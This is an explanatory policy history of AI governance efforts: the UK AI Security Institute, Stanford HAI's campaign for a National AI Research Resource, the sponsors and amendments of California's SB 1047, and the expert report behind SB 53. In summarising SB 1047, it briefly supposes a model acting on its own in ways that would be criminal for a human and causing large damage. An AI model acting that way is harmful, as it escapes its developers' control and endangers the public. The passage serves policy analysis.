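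Mian told MPs that the supposed division between people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction had been "massively oversold". Clifford said he considered bias a safety risk and described a demonstration at the summit in which a model gave less ambitious advice to users who seemed working class. The taskforce's partners also included the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits and the Collective Intelligence Project, which was to design tests of social effects. Hogarth had agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. The department did not answer Byline Times' questions about the other advisers.

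Clifford's later career has revived the argument. The Labour government recruited him to devise its AI plan, according to Sifted's *Matt Clifford steps down as UK prime minister’s advisor on AI*. He now leads international affairs at Anthropic, where Sunak also has a role. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* calls him Britain's "best-connected AI lobbyist". A job he took years later is poor evidence of his motives in 2023, but it shows how easily people move between the institute's founding circle and the companies whose models it tests.

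### The AI Security Institute

The institute, created by Sunak's Conservative government, continued under Labour after the July 2024 election. By January 2025, it had tested 16 models, at least three of them before their public release. TIME put its budget at about ten times that of its American counterpart. But Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, told the magazine that the science was too weak to certify any model as safe. The institute often withheld its results, and outsiders could rarely tell whether companies had acted on them.

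On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, changed the AI Safety Institute's name to the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This removed much of the broader agenda that Clifford and Mian had cited in answer to their critics. Testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities, which Sunak and the companies had agreed on in May 2023, remained central to its work.

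Renaming the institute gave it no new legal power. Labour had promised "binding regulation" of the companies developing the most powerful models, which could have replaced the voluntary agreements, but no bill had reached Parliament when Kyle made his announcement. The taskforce's original purpose has since passed to other parts of government. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* announces another AI taskforce for the prime minister, chaired by Lord Vallance, to pursue economic growth and better public services.

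## The campaign for a National AI Research Resource

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) began asking the US government in 2019 to provide academics with computing power and data for AI research. Congress created a task force to study the idea in 2021, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's basic research, began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024. By September 2026, Congress had not made the resource permanent or provided the $2.6 billion that the task force wanted.

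### The cost of AI research

Stanford HAI's co-directors, John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li, called for a "National Research Cloud" on 28 March 2020, in HAI's *National AI Research Resource* (2020). Their main example was Meena, a chatbot Google had just announced. Training it had taken nearly $1.5 million of computing, far more than a university could spend on one project. Academics also struggled to get data, because companies or the government held most of it.

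The research cloud would give AI researchers cheap access to powerful computers, government datasets and staff who knew how to use both. In Axios' *Stanford experts call for national resource for AI research* (2020), Etchemendy said there was "no way" for someone at a college in a state like Kansas to do this research.

*Building a National AI Research Resource* (Ho, King and colleagues, 2021), a white paper that HAI commissioned, added figures on academia's loss of talent. In 2011 new AI PhDs were about as likely to go into academia as into industry. Ten years later two-thirds went into industry and less than a quarter into academia. Ho and colleagues feared that companies would neglect basic research that takes decades to pay off. But salaries could explain much of the shift, and cheaper computing would not close the pay gap.

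Others also noticed the problem. President Trump had told agencies in February 2019 to improve researchers' access to federal data and computing. That August, *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (Gil and Selman, 2019) set out the research community's priorities. The first recommendation in the Computing Research Association's *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for AI Research in the US is Released* (2019) is a "National AI Infrastructure". Li chaired one of the roadmap's workshops, so it isn't a fully independent source of the idea. VentureBeat's *AWS, Google, and Mozilla back national AI research cloud bill in Congress* (2020) credits HAI with proposing a research cloud first. Stanford HAI's own campaign page, *National AI Research Resource*, describes Li and Etchemendy only as "one of the first" to call for it.

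### How the proposal became law

In 2019 HAI began organising a joint letter to the president and Congress from the heads of 22 universities. HAI said in its March 2020 announcement that it was holding the letter back while they dealt with the pandemic, but the white paper later claimed that HAI had published the letter that month. The earlier statement is more reliable. The letter had gone out by the end of June, when VentureBeat reported on it.

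The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), the advisory body that later called for controls on chipmaking equipment, made a very similar proposal in March 2020. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) called for a task force and a five-year pilot, with $25 million for the first year. A footnote cites HAI's call as "a similar proposal", but the memo's wording is also close to that of the universities' letter, which HAI has since posted as *National Research Cloud*. The letter puts the cost of training a leading language model at tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of dollars, then says that "the expertise required to make effective use of these resources" is not widely held and that this limits progress to a few institutions and fields. The memo makes these points in the same order and in nearly the same words.

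The matching text is nearly conclusive evidence that HAI influenced the commission. HAI had not yet released the letter, so someone at the commission had probably seen a draft, or the same person had worked on both documents. The posted letter is undated, so HAI could have borrowed from the commission instead, but this is less likely because HAI had been collecting signatures since 2019.

The commission's wording in turn reached the law. The commission had named the scheme the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) and described it as providing "access to compute resources, co-located with" government data. Senators Rob Portman and Martin Heinrich used that name when they introduced the U.S. Senate's *National AI Research Resource Task Force Act of 2020* (2020) that June. The definition quoted in AIP's *National AI Research Resource Task Force Act of 2020* repeats the phrase about co-located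 resources, which does not appear in the universities' letter. The bill also put NSF and the White House science office in charge of creating the task force. The commission had wanted these two bodies to lead it, whereas HAI had asked for joint chairs from academia and government.

HAI therefore probably supplied part of the argument, and the commission supplied much of the text. The white paper discloses that Stanford also lobbied for the bill and that Russell Wald, HAI's policy director and a co-author of the paper, built a coalition to support it. The trade news site MeriTalk named nine universities that endorsed the bill.

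Amazon Web Services, Google, IBM and Nvidia also backed the bill, and all of them could expect to sell computing to the new resource. Amazon and Google had executives on the commission as well: Andrew Jassy, then head of Amazon's cloud business, and Andrew Moore, then head of AI at Google Cloud.

Congress included the bill in the defence act for fiscal year 2021, which became law on 1 January 2021 after Congress overrode Trump's veto, which was unrelated to AI research. Stanford HAI's *How to Build a National AI Research Resource* calls the initiative "successful" based on that vote, although Congress had agreed only to a study and had left out the $25 million pilot.

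### Three designs

The Biden administration appointed the task force in June 2021, with four members each from government, universities and private organisations. Li was one of the 12. HAI published its white paper that October, early enough to inform the task force's work.

| | HAI's white paper, 2021 | Task force's plan, 2023 | Pilot, 2024–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Rent commercial cloud services at first; test publicly owned machines for later | Supercomputers, cloud services and other machines from several providers | Federally funded machines, plus services from companies |
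| Who runs it | A federally funded research centre, then a public–private partnership | An independent operator, overseen by one agency and a committee of several | NSF with other agencies; a university centre is taking over operations |
| Who gets access | Academics, their students, and agencies that contribute data | Researchers and students at universities, non-profits, start-ups and small businesses | Researchers, teachers and students nationwide |
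| Data | Government data, starting with the least sensitive | Open and legally protected data, in separate zones | Data from agencies and partners, with separate NSF programmes to prepare more |

Ho and colleagues recommended public computing because owning machines is cheaper if researchers keep them busy nearly all the time. They also recommended commercial computing because providers could start sooner and many researchers already knew their software.

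Data was a harder problem than computing. HAI had hoped to open up health records from Medicare and the Department of Veterans Affairs, but the Privacy Act of 1974 limits how agencies share records about individuals. The white paper therefore advised against making the resource a separate federal agency. It suggested starting with safer data, such as satellite images, and requiring researchers to apply for more sensitive data for each project.

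The task force's plan has a similar system of graded access to data. The similarity is weak evidence of HAI's influence, because the law already required the task force to plan for computing and government data together, and specialists in government data had used such systems for years. HAI and the task force also disagreed about who should get access, so Li's seat evidently did not let HAI dictate the plan. Stanford HAI (2022) advised limiting access to higher education for the first three years, but the task force included start-ups and small businesses.

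### What $2.6 billion would have bought

The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Most of it would pay for computers, data and other resources, in three rounds of $750 million, one every two years. The operator would need $55 million to $65 million a year, and outside evaluation another $5 million:

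3 × $750 million = $2.25 billion

6 × ($55 million to $65 million) = $330 million to $390 million

6 × $5 million = $30 million

The total is between $2.61 billion and $2.67 billion. According to Federal News Network, the task force told Congress that the resource could begin operating within 21 months with enough money.

Spread evenly, the $2.25 billion would be $375 million a year. That would pay for 250 training runs at Meena's cost, but fewer than four at $100 million, the figure Jack Clark used for the most expensive runs of early 2024. The plan could have supported many academic projects of moderate size, but it could not have let universities keep up with the leading companies, whose costs had risen enormously since HAI chose Meena as its example.

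### Who would the resource subsidise?

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the power of large technology companies, objected that the resource would subsidise the companies that already dominated AI, because if the government rented computing for academics, much of the money would go to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this objection in the white paper and note that the scheme would be hard to launch without cloud or hardware companies. The first step they proposed, subsidised commercial cloud accounts, would have sent federal money directly to those companies.

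HAI also had a conflict of interest. The white paper discloses that Amazon Web Services, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI gave the institute money and cloud computing, and that the Stanford laboratory run by the paper's lead author, Daniel Ho, had received cloud credits. It also says that no donor took part in the research. The recommendation to test public machines, which could eventually compete with the donors' services, is some evidence that this is true.

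Ho and colleagues conceded that a research cloud would not shift "the centralization of power within the tech industry" and was no substitute for antitrust law. But they argued that it would let outsiders examine large models for bias and privacy violations, and would support research that companies had no commercial reason to do. This is a fair reply to anyone who expected the scheme to break up the industry, but it doesn't address the complaint about where the money goes. Publicly owned computers would only partly address that complaint, because the government would still have to buy the chips, most likely from Nvidia. Without public help, though, academics either rent from the same companies or go without the computing power.

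During the pilot, Nvidia pledged computing and software worth $30 million, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. These gifts weaken the charge that the resource subsidizes technology companies, but the companies decide what to give and when to stop, and students who learn on their products may keep using them.

### A pilot without a permanent budget

The task force had suggested a pilot that could start before the full resource was ready. President Biden's 2023 executive order directed NSF to launch one, and NSF did so in January 2024. NSF and the Energy Department chose the first 35 projects that May. An NSF page lists more than 600 research projects and 6,000 students, in every state, with help from 13 other federal agencies and 28 outside partners. By September 2026 the number of projects had passed 800, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National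 AI Research Resource*. These figures are good evidence of demand but don't measure how much computing each project received, which may have been anything from a small amount of cloud credit to weeks on a supercomputer.

The CREATE AI Act, first introduced in 2023, would establish the resource in law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer reintroduced it in the House in 2025, and Heinrich and three other senators from both parties did the same in the Senate in 2026, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*. Technology trade associations support the bill, and a Senate committee approved an earlier version. In September the resource still lacked permanent status. Even if the bill passed, Congress would normally still decide each year how much the resource could spend.

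NSF continued the pilot after Trump revoked Biden's order, and Trump's AI Action Plan backed it in July 2025. GovExec (2026) reports that the pilot had been due to expire in January 2026. That September, NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) $35 million over five years to run an operations centre for the resource with the Texas Advanced Computing Center.

$35 million / 5 = $7 million a year

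That is about an eighth of the minimum the task force had budgeted for an operator. The money covers operations and coordination but not infrastructure such as computers, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*.

Another NSF programme announced in 2026 offers $100 million for regional AI hubs, initially up to ten. It also relies on outside computing, which states, universities, philanthropists and companies are to contribute, while NSF pays for coordination and training. Even if the whole sum counted towards the national resource, the two programmes would total $135 million, about 5% of what the task force requested.

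NSF's leaders have adjusted their aims accordingly. Ellen Zegura, a senior NSF official, said in FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda* that the agency would be "priced out" of the most powerful computing and wanted to give many researchers access to the level below. She added that researchers still had to be "in shooting distance" of the top, or they could not develop a promising idea at scale. The agency had lost more than 500 workers in 2025.

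### Credit for the idea and for the money

HAI probably shaped the idea. It turned a general worry about computing costs into a request for a specific task force, recruited 22 universities and probably supplied sentences that the national security commission used. But some federal help for researchers was likely anyway. NSF already had a programme, CloudBank, that gave academics access to commercial clouds, and officials were also working on the subject, as NITRD's *Recommendations for Leveraging Cloud Computing Resources for Federally Funded Artificial Intelligence Research* (2020) shows. Without HAI, Congress might have expanded those efforts instead of commissioning a plan for a single national resource, or might have commissioned the plan later.

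HAI has a much weaker claim to credit for the funding than for the study. A study costs little, so universities, cloud companies and senators from both parties could all support one without giving anything up. Spending $2.6 billion would have meant raising NSF's budget or taking money from other research, and HAI's coalition did not get Congress to do either. The pilot could begin without either because agencies already had supercomputers and companies were willing to contribute. The 2026 operations centre has an even weaker connection to HAI's campaign, and NSF presents it as carrying out a recommendation of Trump's AI Action Plan.

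## An advocacy group as sponsor of California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the largest AI models guard against catastrophic harm. Three advocacy groups officially sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The legislature passed a much-amended version in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

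### What a sponsor does in California

In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside organisation that proposes the bill to a legislator or helps to draft it, and then promotes it by finding supporters, sending witnesses to hearings and answering questions from committee staff. The legislator who introduces the bill is called its author; in Congress, that member is called the sponsor. The author decides what goes into the bill, and the legislature's lawyers put it into legal language.

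Sponsorship makes outside influence unusually easy to see, because committee staff name a bill's sponsors in an analysis published before a hearing. For a hearing on 2 April 2024, the California Senate Judiciary Committee named all three sponsors of SB 1047 on the first page of its analysis and quoted their arguments at length. By contrast, RAND's part in Biden's executive order became public only because Politico obtained a recording of an internal meeting. But a sponsor's name on a bill doesn't show which clauses it wrote, and the committee's staff did not identify them.

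### From discussion evenings to an outline bill

Wiener got the idea for SB 1047 in 2023 at "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the future of AI, according to the New York Times, as quoted by the blog Astral Codex Ten. The blog's writer, who supported the bill, adds that his former girlfriend once went to Wiener's office to explain the risks of AI to him.

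In September 2023 Senator Scott Wiener published an outline, SB 294, as an "intent bill", which California legislators use to collect comments before they write the full text. In his office's press release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, he proposed that companies training models above some level of compute should test them for dangers, disclose how they would respond to any they found, and be liable for foreseeable harm. Cloud providers would have to identify customers who rented enough computing to train such models. The state would also build CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and small companies.

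Most of SB 1047's main elements had therefore been published before the sponsors formally joined. Nathan Calvin, the CAIS Action Fund's senior policy counsel, said on a podcast in May 2024 that Wiener had published the outline and then "approached us and the other co-sponsors for help fleshing that out". CAIS may have advised him informally before that, since Calvin also said that inquiries from policymakers, including Wiener, were one reason for setting up the Action Fund.

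The press release names only one organisation as having been consulted on the outline, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group founded by Paul Christiano, who joined the advisory board of the British taskforce that same month. The release calls the companies' main duty "responsible scaling", a term that ARC's researchers and Anthropic were only just introducing for policies that tie the development of stronger models to safety tests. Because the term was so new and the consultation is on record, its use is fairly strong evidence that ARC influenced the outline. Critics who later asked who was behind the bill focused much more on CAIS.

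Astral Codex Ten credits Economic Security California Action, a progressive group that campaigns on economic inequality, with the idea for CalCompute, but the press release traces it to Stanford's proposal for a National Research Cloud. Economic Security did not invent the idea, though it may have persuaded Wiener to include a cluster in the bill.

Its influence is clearer on another clause, which required cloud providers and developers of the largest models to publish uniform prices. In the committee's analysis, it is the only sponsor that argues for the clause, saying that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could favour their own partners. Encode Justice, a youth organisation, mainly recruited supporters, including more than 100 members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. According to Astral Codex Ten's anonymous sources, the groups combined the policies they each wanted into a single bill.

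### Who wrote the text

Pirate Wires, which opposed SB 1047, made the strongest claim about who wrote it. In July 2024, Brandon Gorrell wrote there that the CAIS Action Fund had written the bill "in all but name". Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* extended the claim to Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS. Gorrell's evidence is that Wiener asked the group for help and that Hendrycks explained the bill's provisions in detail online and testified for it. This evidence proves close involvement, but Gorrell doesn't quote any draft of the bill.

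Calvin said that the sponsors provided "technical advising" while Wiener and his staff "made the final call" on everything in the bill. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because a sponsor can write most of a bill's text and still leave the author to decide what to keep. Calvin also had a reason to play down his group's role, because opponents were presenting it as sinister. After the veto, Wiener defended the bill's quality by saying that "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" had crafted it. He named nobody, but he was clearly not claiming to have written it alone.

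Parts of the bill's text have other documented sources. The compute threshold and the definition of a computing cluster came from Biden's order. Committee staff worked out a new definition of "artificial intelligence" with Wiener and others, drawing on wording from NIST and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Wiener told the committee that he had modelled the duties on practices that leading AI companies had pioneered.

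In *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, published by his office, Senator Scott Wiener described the bill as building on steps that California's government had already taken. He mentioned Biden's order as the start of new federal standards, but argued that California had to act because Congress was paralysed and the order's future was in doubt. The committee's staff found the bill's duties "generally aligned" with the order's focus. That overstates the similarity, because the order made companies report on their models, whereas SB 1047 would have forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

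CAIS probably drafted much of the safety section, since Wiener had asked for help with it and CAIS was the only sponsor with its own AI researchers. Drafts from Wiener's office could show whether it did, but none appear to be public.

### What the first version required

The version of March 2024 was built around a "positive safety determination". Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out that the model would have a "hazardous capability", allowing for later modifications by other people. The bill defined this as an ability that would make any of the following much easier to cause:

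- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- at least $500 million of damage from a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human
- other threats of comparable severity

A developer that could rule these out had to certify that under penalty of perjury. One that could not could still train the model, but first had to protect it from theft, build in a way to shut down every copy under the developer's control, and write a safety and security protocol describing its tests and precautions. After training, the developer had to test the model and could not release it if an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained.

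Trade associations called this a catch-22, because a developer can't test a model before training it. Committee staff pointed out that the associations had misread the bill, which required developers only to determine whether they could give the assurance. Most developers would probably have found that they couldn't, and would have trained their models under the safeguards.

A new Frontier Model Division in the state's technology department would have collected the certificates, issued guidance and accredited outside assessors. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. The attorney general could have sued for up to 10% of a model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million on that basis, the limits would have been $10 million and $30 million. Courts could also have ordered a developer to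 delete a model, but only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

### The amendments of summer 2024

By July the bill required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models would not cause a catastrophe, instead of depending on the safety determination. On 23 July Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill only if legislators changed it substantially. It wanted companies to write and publish their own safety protocols, and the state to punish them mainly when a poor protocol had contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so officials might impose the wrong ones.

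On 15 August the committee passed a heavily amended bill. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists the changes, which can be compared with Anthropic's requests.

| Subject | Version of March 2024 | Final bill | Anthropic's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal standard | Rule out hazardous capabilities, or adopt safeguards | "Reasonable care", judged partly by the quality of the protocol | Granted in part |
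| Safety protocol | Sent to the new division | Published with redactions | Granted |
| False statements | Perjury | Civil penalties | Granted |
| Frontier Model Division | Created | Dropped; an existing agency takes some of its powers | Mostly granted |
| Fines where no harm has occurred | Allowed | Only for an imminent risk; injunctions remain possible | Granted in part |
| Modifying another developer's model | No minimum cost | Duties begin at $10 million | Granted, slightly altered |
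| Uniform prices | Required | Dropped | Granted |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Required | Kept | Refused |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | Kept | Refused; it wanted 15 days |

The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Wiener acknowledged the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. Others had asked for some of the same changes. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had attacked the perjury clause, and Calvin attributes the end of uniform pricing to start-ups as well as larger companies. The best evidence for Anthropic's own influence is in the details of its requests. It had proposed a threshold for modified models of $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. It had also asked that developers not have to specify every test before training began, and the amended bill moved that requirement to just before release.

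Although other changes since March had loosened the bill, its audit requirements became stricter. The first version mentioned outside audits only "as appropriate". The Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill but did not sponsor it, asked for mandatory independent audits, and the Judiciary Committee's staff also suggested them. The bill required them by mid-July, and in August legislators made the state's rules for auditors binding.

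The final version, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) summarises it, still required developers to protect their models, be able to shut them down, and take reasonable care against critical harm. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill was now "halfway" between its own version and the original, and that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, though it was "not certain of this". The sponsors later overstated Anthropic's support by listing this as a statement that the bill was good on balance, as did Astral Codex Ten by describing the company as having come out in support.

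### The opposition

Opposition grew even as the bill became milder. The Senate passed it 32–1 in May (LegiScan, *CA SB1047*). The Assembly passed it 49–15 in August (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*), and the Senate's final vote was 29–9 (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, which makes it hard to believe some critics' claim that the biggest companies had designed it to keep out competitors. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, supported the bill.

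Andreessen Horowitz sent Wiener the fullest version of the opponents' case on 2 August. The firm claimed that the bill would affect start-ups, because many had raised well over $100 million to train their models. But the bill's $100 million test applied to the cost of training one model, not the total a company had raised. The firm had a better point about start-ups that modify other companies' models, and the $10 million threshold mostly addressed it two weeks later.

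The firm also argued that existing law forbids bioweapons and large cyberattacks. Those laws punish the attacker, whereas Wiener wanted to make developers take precautions beforehand. The complaint that the bill was vague is harder to dismiss, since the Judiciary Committee's staff had called the March wording "arguably overly vague". No court has ruled on the firm's constitutional objection that California would be regulating developers with no connection to the state.

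Some of the most damaging criticism came from Wiener's own party. Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, opposed the bill. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) raised serious concerns in a letter to Newsom on 15 August. Four days later they told the Assembly's speaker that the amendments had improved the bill but left "substantial problems with the underlying construct".

### The Gray Swan dispute

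On 16 July 2024 the AI safety company Gray Swan announced its public launch, with Hendrycks as a co-founder. He had testified for SB 1047 two weeks earlier. Gorrell argued that Hendrycks stood to profit from a law he had helped write, because developers would need to show that their models were safe and Gray Swan sold tools for testing and protecting them.

Hendrycks replied that the audits in the bill were the kind an accounting firm does, checking whether a company had done what it said it would. He wrote that Gray Swan had no plans to offer them and that he was only an adviser there. Gorrell answered that an auditor would need test data, which Gray Swan's products could supply, and that the company's website listed Hendrycks as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor". Hendrycks later gave up his shares. Astral Codex Ten, whose writer is sympathetic, values them at about $20 million, though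 shares in a young private company are hard to value.

Hendrycks had a real potential conflict of interest, and giving up his shares was the right remedy. Gray Swan was not yet publicly known when he testified, so legislators could have considered his stake only if he had told them about it. But the stake is a weak explanation for the bill, because CAIS had been warning about catastrophic risks since at least its extinction statement of May 2023, and according to the public record, the call for compulsory audits came from the Future of Life Institute and committee staff.

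Opponents had financial interests too. Andreessen Horowitz disclosed in its letter that it had invested in nearly 100 AI developers. Astral Codex Ten quotes a complaint that Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford co-director behind the research cloud campaign, attacked the bill in Fortune without mentioning her AI start-up, which Andreessen Horowitz had backed.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom's main objection was that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted regulation based on empirical evidence.

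Newsom was right that small models can be dangerous, and Sara Hooker had made a similar argument against compute thresholds that July. Legislators had dropped the clause in the March version that covered models of similar performance, after trade associations complained that nobody could tell which models it included. The final bill let a state agency change the compute threshold from 2027, but it kept the $100 million cost test, so a cheap and dangerous model would still have been exempt. Even so, the objection is a reason to broaden the bill rather than veto it, since the veto left small and large models equally unregulated. Covering small models would also have burdened the start-ups that most opponents said they were protecting.

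The objection about high-risk settings makes sense for a model that screens job applicants or helps doctors. It applies poorly to the harms the bill was mainly meant to prevent, because someone using a model to make a weapon will not follow rules for high-risk uses. In such cases, the developer may be the only party that can take precautions in time.

Newsom's request for evidence is more persuasive. Wiener himself told the Judiciary Committee that existing models did not yet have hazardous capabilities, only "warning signs", and Anthropic considered the science of preventing catastrophe too young for detailed rules. But much of SB 1047 consisted of testing, which is needed to get that evidence.

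*Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, 2024) reports Wiener's complaint that Newsom's office had not raised these criticisms while the bill could still be changed. Astral Codex Ten's writer suspects that donors mattered more than the stated reasons. He points to Ron Conway, an investor who apparently lobbied against the bill and had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a 2021 recall vote. That would be a motive, but he offers no evidence that Conway changed Newsom's mind and admits he doesn't fully understand why Conway cared. The appeals from Democrats in Congress are at least documented.

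Public opinion evidently did not decide the bill's fate. The sponsors claimed that 77% of California voters supported it. In a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on, the bill still led by a wide margin, 62% to 25%.

### What the sponsors changed

Wiener would probably have introduced an AI safety bill in 2024 without these three sponsors, because he had already published the outline and promised a full text by January. The sponsors did influence what the bill contained and how far it got. CAIS probably supplied much of the detail in the safety duties, and the coalition they assembled helped the bill pass both houses despite opposition from most of the industry. The August amendments removed some of what the sponsors had put in, including Economic Security's pricing clause.

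The sponsors may also have made a veto more likely by asking for too much at first. Anthropic told Newsom that the bill drew so much opposition partly because its proponents had "underrated" the harm done by unnecessary burdens "until very late in the process". Anthropic's judgement was self-interested, since the law would have covered it, but Wiener's next bill, in 2025, gives it some support. That bill left out most of the duties that companies had disliked, kept CalCompute and whistleblower protections, and won both Anthropic's endorsement and Newsom's signature.

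## A commissioned expert report and California's SB 53

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he asked three scholars to advise California on how to govern advanced AI. Their final report came out on 17 June 2025. Three weeks later Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, added many of its recommendations to a much smaller bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The report gave Wiener a strong argument for the new bill and was the source of some of its provisions, but some of the report's recommendations did not survive opposition to the bill.

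### The working group

Three people led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models: Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI); Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank; and Jennifer Chayes, dean of computing at Berkeley. Twenty other scholars worked on the report, including Daniel Ho, who had led HAI's white paper on a national research cloud. All took part in a personal capacity, so the report does not represent the views of Carnegie or the universities.

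Li had publicly attacked SB 1047, and Wiener's opponents could hardly dismiss a report she had co-led as the work of his allies.

Newsom had asked for help with the use and governance of generative AI, including guardrails to minimise "material risks". In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) interpreted this request as mainly about the most capable models, and left out topics such as jobs and the environmental effects of data centres. They also declined to argue for or against any particular bill.

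Bommasani and colleagues published a draft in March 2025, after review by outside experts including Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, who had co-written *Frontier AI Regulation*, and Helen Toner of CSET. More than 60 people and organisations then sent comments, with academia, business and civil society each supplying at least a quarter. The published summary of the comments doesn't name the senders, so outsiders can rarely trace a change in the final version to a particular company or think tank.

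Some commenters thought compute thresholds were useful and necessary, while others wanted the group to dismiss them more firmly. The final version criticises thresholds based only on training compute more strongly than the draft did. It also has a fuller discussion of whistleblowers who are not employees and more evidence of danger from the newest models, including a finding that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test.

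### What the report recommended

Bommasani and colleagues argue that governments need more evidence about frontier AI, and that AI companies hold much of it. They draw on the history of tobacco and oil, where companies knew about the harm their products did and misled the public. Some commenters replied that AI companies are more open, since many already publish safety reports. But in a 2024 index of how much the main developers disclose, the average score was 34% for training data, 31% for measures to reduce risk and 15% for the effects of models once in use.

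The report's approach is "trust but verify". Companies would publish information about how they obtain data, test models, reduce risks and protect model weights, and outsiders would check it. Researchers who test models without a contract would get a legal safe harbour, because companies' terms of service often forbid such work. Developers would have to report harmful incidents, and users could report them voluntarily. The definition of a harmful incident would be narrow at first so that officials were not overwhelmed.

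Bommasani and colleagues note that most existing whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts. An employee who reports that a company has released a model in breach of its own safety policy may have no protection, because the release may be legal. They suggest that legislators consider covering such cases, and they describe including contractors as a trade-off between accountability and cost.

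### SB 53 before and after the report

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). A copy of the bill dated 5 March, about two weeks before the draft report, already contained whistleblower protections and CalCompute, the public computing cluster carried over from SB 1047, so neither can have come from the report (AGORA, *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)*, 2025). Some supporters of AI safety laws were disappointed that the bill had no reporting or auditing requirements, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025).

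The Senate passed this smaller bill 37–0 in May. Wiener rewrote it on 8 July, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection amended it further on 16 July. The last amendments, on 5 September, produced the text that Newsom signed.

| Subject | Bill in March 2025 | Report in June 2025 | Bill after the July amendments | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | None | Publish safety and security practices | Large developers publish a detailed protocol | Large developers publish a framework and must comply with it |
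| Transparency reports | None | Disclose tests, and how free outside testers were | Results of tests, with the terms given to outside testers | Summaries of tests, and how far outsiders took part |
| Incidents | None | Developers must report, users may | Report to the attorney general within 15 days, or to law enforcement within 24 hours if danger is imminent | Same deadlines, but the emergency services office takes most reports and fewer events count |
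| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protect them, perhaps including contractors | Employees and contractors | Only employees responsible for handling safety risks |
| Outside checks | None | Independent assessment; safe harbour for researchers | Yearly audits from 2030 | No required audits and no safe harbour |
| CalCompute | Planned | Outside the report's scope | Planned | Planned, if the legislature funds it |

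Wiener told the committee that his bill was "drawing recommendations from Governor Newsom's working group report", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). He had a reason to stress this, since Newsom would decide whether to sign the bill, but two passages in its July text support his claim.

The first concerns outside testing. Bommasani and colleagues want the public to know how much time and access testers had before a model's release, whether the developer paid them, and whether they could disclose their findings. Wiener's bill required developers to publish "the time and extent of predeployment access", whether the testers were independent, and any limits on what they could tell the public.

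The other passage is about thresholds. The report lists three practical considerations:

1. how early a developer can know whether a threshold applies
2. how easily anyone can measure the quantity
3. whether outsiders can verify it

The July bill required the attorney general to consider nearly the same three points, in the same order, when updating the definition of a "large developer". It also used the report's term "external verifiability". These matches are too specific to be explained by a shared interest in transparency, so whoever drafted the bill almost certainly worked from the report.

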